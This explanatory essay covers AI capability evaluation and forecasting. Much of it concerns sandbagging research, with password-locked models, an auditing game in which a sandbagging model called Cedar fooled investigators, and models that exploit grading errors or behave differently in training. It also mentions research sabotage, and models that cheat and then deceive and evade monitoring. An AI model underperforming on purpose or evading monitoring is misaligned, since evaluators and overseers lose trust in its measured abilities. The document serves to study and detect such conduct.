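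Small token budgets underestimate models most on long tasks. In cybersecurity and software, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Models completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the best models' time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its cybersecurity tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that each time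 the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, performance rose by a similar amount, with no plateau in the range tested.

However, more computing time doesn't always help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents assigned to improve other models through further training. When the target was a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder targets, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and rarely found a better one. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) compared extra computation with extra information. Extra computation had an effect of 0.131 on the smallest model's success, but only 0.010 on GPT-5.6's and 0.007 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's, too little to distinguish from zero. At the points where all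 six models usually failed, extra information still had an effect of between 0.12 and 0.25 on every model's success. A strong model may therefore need both a large budget to finish a long task and a missing fact to get past an obstacle. A tester who supplies only one can mistake the lack of the other for inability.

The effect of prompts is harder to predict. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried sixteen prompts, including irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Even irrelevant text sometimes raised a model's score, and different models responded to different prompts, so a prompt's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

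A little further training can have a large effect. Taylor and colleagues trained a small Llama model on one worked example of a reasoning task, and its accuracy on that kind of task rose by 10 points, although nobody had hidden any ability in it. But training can also teach a model to pass a particular test rather than the skill being tested. After training on one example of noughts and crosses, most models won or drew nearly every game, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could repeat the winning sequence.

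Tools are difficult to measure separately because testers usually provide them together with prompts and other software. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that estimated the benefit of elicitation techniques as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation. Davidson and colleagues had already argued in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, that developers could get large gains from a model they had already trained. A single multiplier is of limited use to testers, though, because the newer results vary so much between tasks.

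### A forecaster who expected too little

The software around a model, called scaffolding, decides when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with its output. In 2026 it contributed to a large change of view at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an earlier prediction about software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. The prediction was that the time horizon on these tasks would be about four times as long as on the test suite of METR, an organization that measures AI abilities. By March the estimated ratio was about 20, and more than 100 seemed plausible.

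The author wrote scaffolding and tried it on two software projects that might each take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Basic scaffolding had not been enough to bring out this performance. The models could write a set of tests, try to pass it, correct what failed and repeat this at length, so they could usually recover from a bad decision. The scaffolding also made up for specific faults. Claude Opus 4.5 had tended to skip large parts of a job, but better instructions and supervision by other software kept it working.

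The author attributed most of the gap to METR's tasks themselves, which are harder to check and to improve step by step, rather than to weak testing. Better scaffolding might make a moderately big difference on those tasks. On a research task that needed good ideas, the same system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent much of its time on small adjustments. The models' poor judgment still limited them when they had more scaffolding.

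The author did not name the projects, so nobody else can repeat these trials. But the results hardly changed with different prompts and settings, and AISI describes a similar result from the research group Epoch, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs that would take an engineer weeks. Partly because of the software results, the author raised the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The post also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that scaffolding matters when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once). If a model with only basic scaffolding fails a task that large, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

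### What no successes can rule out

Testers often report that a model never succeeded. Suppose it failed all 60 of its attempts, and let p be its true chance of success on each. If the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

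A success rate well below 5% can still be dangerous. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model has a 74% chance of failing all 60 attempts, but over 1,000 attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. Few groups could run that many attempts on long tasks. They would do better to make the task easier, by giving hints or splitting it into stages, and see how far the model gets.

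Whether such low rates matter depends on the threat model. Someone breaking into a computer network can often try again and tell when an attempt has worked, but a model that tries to sabotage its developer's research may have only one chance, because a clumsy attempt would expose it.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 12 FrontierMath problems under each feedback condition, for 60 runs per model per condition. If a model failed all 60 runs in such a test, and its five runs on a problem always succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only 12 independent observations and the upper bound would be about 22%. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so if a model fails 60 times with a poor prompt, its success rate with a good one is still unknown.

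### Experiments with hidden abilities

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If it does, even 58,000 failures wouldn't show that it lacks the ability. Researchers can't easily study natural cases, because they would need to know what the model could really do. Instead, they hide an ability in a model themselves and see which methods recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to do their best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked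 other subjects, even when they had different passwords.

The method needs good demonstrations. When these came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level the password unlocked, however many the researchers used. They note that this weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The need for good demonstrations is a serious limitation for the most capable systems, whose hidden abilities may exceed those of anyone who could write one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers needed no demonstrations and recovered most of the performance on coding and criticism. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

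In those experiments the researchers knew that something was hidden. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether people could find out. One team prepared five models, of which three were honest and two sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed unless a trigger was present. The team gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 hours of work, without permission to train the models, it classified one of the five correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for use was a sandbagger called Cedar.

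Reading the models' answers failed because Cedar had learned to make the mistakes of a real, weaker model. Prompting failed because it improved honest models about as much. One of the honest models was a small model that the first team had padded to look larger, so the investigators found its poor results suspicious. Probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a network's internal activity, did pick out Cedar, but a habit of using double negatives also triggered them, and the investigators didn't trust them.

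The investigators then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single demonstration restored its performance, and they changed their verdict, but their final score was only two out of five. They ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the one kind of task where it underperformed. Later analysis showed that one demonstration of that task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Demonstrations of other tasks did not improve Oak's performance, though they improved Cedar's, because Cedar underperformed more widely.

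Training models to stop refusing requests also failed. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). *The Elicitation Game* also found that training on a few examples recovers locked abilities. The earlier studies often used training material closer to the test.

Another promising method, adding random noise to a model's parameters, worked less well in a later test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that the noise reliably distinguished sandbagging models, because it could disrupt their underperformance and raise their scores. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method, the best score under noise was on average 9% above the starting score for sandbagging models and 4% above it for the others. The difference was too small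 and variable to show whether any particular model was sandbagging.

Psychologists have a test for patients who may be faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing will score at chance, so a score far below chance means the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a model that scores at chance can still be underperforming deliberately.

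Two newer methods intervene in the model itself. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) identified the attention heads (parts of a network that relate pieces of text to each other) whose connections changed most when a model sandbagged. Disabling these heads restored some of the suppressed ability and left honest performance nearly intact. With an unfamiliar model, though, testers may have no honest behaviour to compare against.

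*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests how to remove sandbagging when good demonstrations are scarce. Training on a weaker model's demonstrations disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then brought out the model's full ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit errors in the grading. The combination failed when the model could tell training from real use, since it could then perform well in training and resume sandbagging later. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, whereas a long research project offers many more places to hide poor work.

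Researchers had made all these models underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist training better. Still, their exercise suggests that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. Removing it is enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do. If the score jumps after training, the old score was too low, whether the cause was deceit or a bad prompt. A group whose threat model depends on deceptive intent also needs to know the cause, and the evidence about causes remains poor.

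### A minimum standard to write down before testing

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. This requirement doesn't specify how much effort is enough. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, and a research group could register its elicitation standard in the same document as its prediction.

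For the token budget, the standard can borrow a measure from McFadyen and colleagues of how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if it is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling of the budget must have added less than about 0.3 points. This threshold is hard to meet. All six models were still above it on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. Measuring such a small gain also takes many runs, because 0.3 points is only 3 successes in 1,000. A small group should therefore choose a looser threshold and say so.

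METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which testers could easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, and advises using whichever version of the model performs best. The standard below combines this advice with the results above.

| Write down before testing | Sign that the test fell short |
|---|---|
| The version of the model: the strongest available, without training to refuse | Some of the failures are refusals, or the developer has a stronger version |
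| The people the test represents, with their money, skill and knowledge | Such people could afford more tokens, or could supply the fact the model lacked |
| At least two kinds of scaffolding, with every tool the task needs | Runs end in faulty tool calls, time limits or a full context window |
| The token budget, and how flat the scores must be at its limit | Scores are still rising at the limit |
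| The number of separate tasks and attempts, and the success rate to rule out | The upper bound exceeds that rate, or most attempts repeat a few tasks |
| Further training on good demonstrations of the same task, followed by a new test | The testers couldn't train the model, or had only a weaker model's answers |
| A rehearsal on a model with a known hidden ability | The testers' methods don't recover the ability |
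| Who will read the failed runs, and how many they will read | Many failures have an easy fix that nobody tried |

METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that an experienced small team could hopefully manage a similar level of elicitation within a month. A group that can't spend a month on every test can reserve the full standard for the premises on which most of its budget depends.

If one of the signs appears, the group should record the score as a lower bound on the model's ability, correct the fault, and repeat the test. Until then, the group should plan for the possibility that the model has the ability.

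## Reading a slowdown in AI progress

A well-run test shows only what one model can do at one moment, so recognizing a plateau requires a series of tests and an idea of how the results would otherwise have continued. Twice since 2024, commentators have suggested that AI progress was stalling. Both times, the main measures of ability showed models improving faster than in earlier years.

### Defining a plateau before looking for one

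A group that wants to act on a plateau has to write down which measure it will use, what the earlier trend was, how far progress must fall below that trend, and for how long. It also needs a way to rule out that the apparent plateau comes from a saturated test, on which models have almost no points left to gain.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how saturation can look like a plateau. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 was therefore more than half of the roughly 7 points available. Before calling flat scores a plateau, a group should read the questions that the best models still get wrong and try a harder test of the same ability.

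Combining many tests on one scale also helps, because harder tests can take over as the old ones fill up. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Models whose θ is far above b all answer correctly, so the question hardly affects how they compare.

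Epoch AI looked for a change of trend by fitting eight curves to the early part of each data set and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. It then moved the dividing point forward and repeated the check. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Using this method to look for a plateau would need a different list of curves, because five of the eight can only bend upward.

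The definition should also state whose progress it covers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running page begun in 2024, separates the industry's best scores by company. It shows that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Someone who followed Anthropic alone would have missed the first change. Following only the industry's best score could also mislead, because one company's stall can look like a stall across the industry.

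### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
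2. It gives an AI model tools and suitable scaffolding, and runs it six times on each task.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct their scores.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by (ln 4)/β doublings. If β is 0.7, that is about two doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

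A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes much sooner. It does not mean that the model can do half of all four-hour jobs, because the test tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and METR's times come from people who started without background knowledge. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, according to a METR note (2026) by one of the measure's main authors.

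According to the same note, a single result should not be given much weight. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Errors had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they grew as models succeeded on nearly all the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

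A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so slower growth past 30 minutes could result from the scale rather than from a slowdown in AI progress.

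These errors determine how long a stall must last before it can be detected reliably. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months, each measurement may be wrong by a factor of two either way (at 95% confidence), and a group will declare a plateau if growth falls to a third of the trend or less. Over six months the trend predicts 1.5 doublings, so the threshold is 0.5 doublings. Measurement error alone would cause a false alarm about 8% of the time. Over twelve months the trend predicts three doublings, the threshold is one doubling, and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3%.

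If a real plateau meant one doubling every two years, the group would detect it about 64% of the time after six months and 76% after twelve. The likelihood ratios are then about 0.64 / 0.083, or 8, and 0.76 / 0.0028, or 270. The second ratio is too high, because companies release models irregularly and errors are larger at current ability levels. But waiting another six months clearly provides much stronger evidence.

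*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results METR published in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a weakness, but nobody can call it a plateau yet because the new tasks have no earlier trend to compare it with.

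Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure greatly overstates what models can do in real work. He calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison extrapolates METR's measure to recent models, for which it is least reliable. Still, a group whose threat model depends on messy research inside a company should look for a plateau in that kind of work, and use METR's suite as a second source.

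### The wall of late 2024

The reports in late 2024 were about pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected a much larger and far better successor within a couple of years. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* inferred that two larger models, OpenAI's Orion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, weren't very impressive, because neither company was selling its model at a premium, although OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for the best version of its reasoning model o1. Sutskever had said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end".

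Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that AI would become more capable through more pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that companies had made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times more computation, but OpenAI soon retired it.

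These claims about pretraining held up well for the next year, but the broader conclusion that AI progress was stalling did not. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index had begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, months before the reports of a slowdown. METR's time horizon began growing about 40% faster that October. Companies had put more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer, and the gains exceeded whatever they lost in pretraining.

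Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that may differ from those in which companies had been training them. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The other three measures covered mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The data therefore rule out a general stall in 2024, but don't show whether abilities that are harder to check also sped up.

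### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt compared the results with an earlier argument that progress in 2025 might be very fast. Such progress could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours on METR's suite by August, but GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

However, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so progress was roughly 50% faster than its historical rate. The result was evidence against an explosive year, and therefore a reason to expect the most extreme scenarios later, but it was not evidence of a slowdown. Someone who judged GPT-5 by their hopes would have seen a plateau even though progress had sped up.

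Several forecasters moved their dates back in 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) collects three examples. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2029 two weeks after GPT-5's release, citing better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Eli Lifland's estimate of about 2032 and Nikola Jurkovic's move from a three-year to a four-year median came earlier in the summer, so they weren't responses to GPT-5. In October, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at San Francisco parties.

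There was no sign of a stall in the following months. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's estimated horizon, though with very wide error bars. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer be scaled up as quickly. This prediction is more useful than "AI will hit a wall" because it includes a cause and a date. As of late 2026 the slowdown hasn't appeared, but the prediction also covers 2027.

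### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might progress from coding assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They scored each quantity by its pace, so that 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast as predicted. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

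The components varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey had also expected too much.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
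- The speed-up of AI research by AI was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging within categories first and then across them gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Direct averaging gives computing power nearly half the weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about it, and computing power was mostly on schedule.

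A simplified example with invented scores reproduces the gap. Suppose the seven computing predictions all score 100%, and the other eight, split evenly among four categories, all score 53%. The average over predictions is (7 × 100 + 8 × 53) / 15, or 75%. The average over categories is (100 + 4 × 53) / 5, or 62%. The authors preferred to average by category because they were more uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce than about the computing power itself. That is a good reason, but their case would be stronger if they had chosen the method before they knew the scores.

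The forecasters also had trouble establishing what they had predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Growth was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which one counted as the forecast. Anyone registering a forecast should save the numbers and the code that produced them along with the graph.

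The authors converted the pace of progress into dates by dividing the scenario's remaining time by that pace. The scenario's final acceleration started about 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, this becomes about 32 months (21 / 0.65), which moves the start to late 2027. The end moves from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They reported that their timelines had lengthened during 2025, with Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding at 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

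They shortened their timelines again in the spring of 2026, and by August they put the pace at about 70 to 90%. But they had also removed the old test-score predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing the test-score predictions would raise the average, and removing the computing power predictions would probably lower it, so the difference between 65% and 70 to 90% is not a pure measure of acceleration.

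AI's contribution to AI research had scored badly, but by November it looked larger. METR had studied it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI abilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz reads this as several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Outsiders can't check the finding closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

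The grading changed the forecasters' dates and eventually their methods. By August they gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and less to time horizons. Research projects that someone started or stopped because of a score are harder to find. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* ends with a list of measures to watch in 2026 but doesn't link any of them to an action. FutureSearch, which had helped with the original forecast, treated the first six months as light evidence for its own slower view and planned to look again six months later. A safety group with the same data could have committed, for example, to moving two researchers from short-term monitoring to foundational work if the pace stayed below 50% for a year. The choice between averaging methods would then have affected staffing, so the group would have had a reason to settle it early.

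### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts. If a text consists of N tokens, and the model gives the i-th one probability pᵢ after seeing the tokens before it, the loss is

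L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and the perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a test of this kind doesn't saturate in the way MMLU did, although nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea.

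OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models were nearly three years apart.

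The near standstill in pretraining that people suspected in 2024 was therefore real, at least at OpenAI, though it later ended. During it, progress accelerated on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon, so anyone tracking only loss would have wrongly reported a plateau in AI progress.

The main objection that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. The table gives figures from his article as reported in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). The score is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

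| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower score.

Kaplan also warns, in Lorica's summary, that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but prefer other proposals. They warn that developers could game the limit, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker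 than it was.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one company's system splits a passage into 30% more tokens than another's, and both models give the whole passage the same probability, the first model's loss per token is 23% lower with no difference in ability. David Manheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

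Loss can also mislead by overstating progress. When OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR showed no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (their note is summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes the faster fall in loss to OpenAI fixing a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

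Loss is still useful for explaining a slowdown that appears in other measures. If an index of abilities flattened while loss kept falling, the cause would probably be later training or the tests. If both flattened, a group would have stronger reason to think that the current approach was reaching its limits.

### What a real plateau would justify

If a plateau passed these checks, a safety group could reasonably expect dangerous abilities to arrive later and move some money from methods it could apply at short notice to research that needs five or ten years. It could also give more weight to work that would still apply under a new AI paradigm, since a long stall would encourage developers to look for one.

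How far a group shifts its priorities should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a group is considering shifting half its budget to slow research. The shift gains one unit of value if the plateau is real and loses four if it isn't, because the group would be unprepared when the abilities arrive and couldn't recover the lost time. The shift is worthwhile only if the probability of a plateau is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

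A group that began with a 10% probability of a slowdown would reach only about 47% after the six-month alarm, which has a likelihood ratio of 8. After a twelve-month alarm it would reach about 85%, even if it cut the likelihood ratio from 270 to 50 to allow for irregular releases. Smaller and reversible steps need less evidence. If hiring one researcher for foundational work would help as much in a slowdown as it would hurt without one, the group could hire once the probability reached 50%.

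Failing to recognize a real plateau also does harm. A group that insists the trend is unbroken will keep choosing projects that produce results within a year, and may never start the longer projects that could have solved the problem in the time available. Repeated warnings of imminent danger would also make officials trust the group less, and it might need their help later. The group would do the same harm if it mistook a temporary burst, such as a company catching up in pretraining, for a lasting acceleration.

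Even if AI progress were certain to plateau, current models would keep the capabilities they have. If they can already help someone break into a computer network, that danger remains, and it may spread as other developers catch up with the leaders. A stall in one method also doesn't show what developers will do next. When pretraining slowed, they turned to reinforcement learning. 极客慢生活 recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. For an alignment group in late 2024, the useful response to the pretraining slowdown would have been to study how models behave when trained with reinforcement learning.

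## Reading a failure to generalize

Models can keep improving overall while still failing at something simple. Four such failures drew wide attention between 2022 and 2025. Some have nearly disappeared from the best models, and others persist in a weaker form. How long each lasted depended mostly on why the models failed, which was often unclear when the result came out.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts that linked a name to a description, such as a composer to a piece of music, and always appeared in one order. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. Larger models, more paraphrases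 and a bigger data set didn't help. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child of one of those parents only 33% of the time.

The models easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues concluded that training had failed to teach the models the basic pattern that a text stating a fact in one order makes the other order more likely too. This matters for safety because it bears on the premise that a model can use what it read in training to work out its own situation. Suppose a training document mentions that a laboratory tests honesty with a story about a failing bank. To recognize the test from the story, a model would have to recall that fact in reverse.

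The reversal curse persists in a weaker form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in a context like the original article, and as known only if it could also answer direct and reverse questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't recall 25–33%. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap, but the best models still failed on 11–12% of facts, according to a later summary under the same title (Calderon and Yona, 2026).

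Much of the reversal curse comes from what models learn to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains from also training on reversed text. But these fixes may only teach the second direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal worked only if training also made the model predict the first-named item, and that the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

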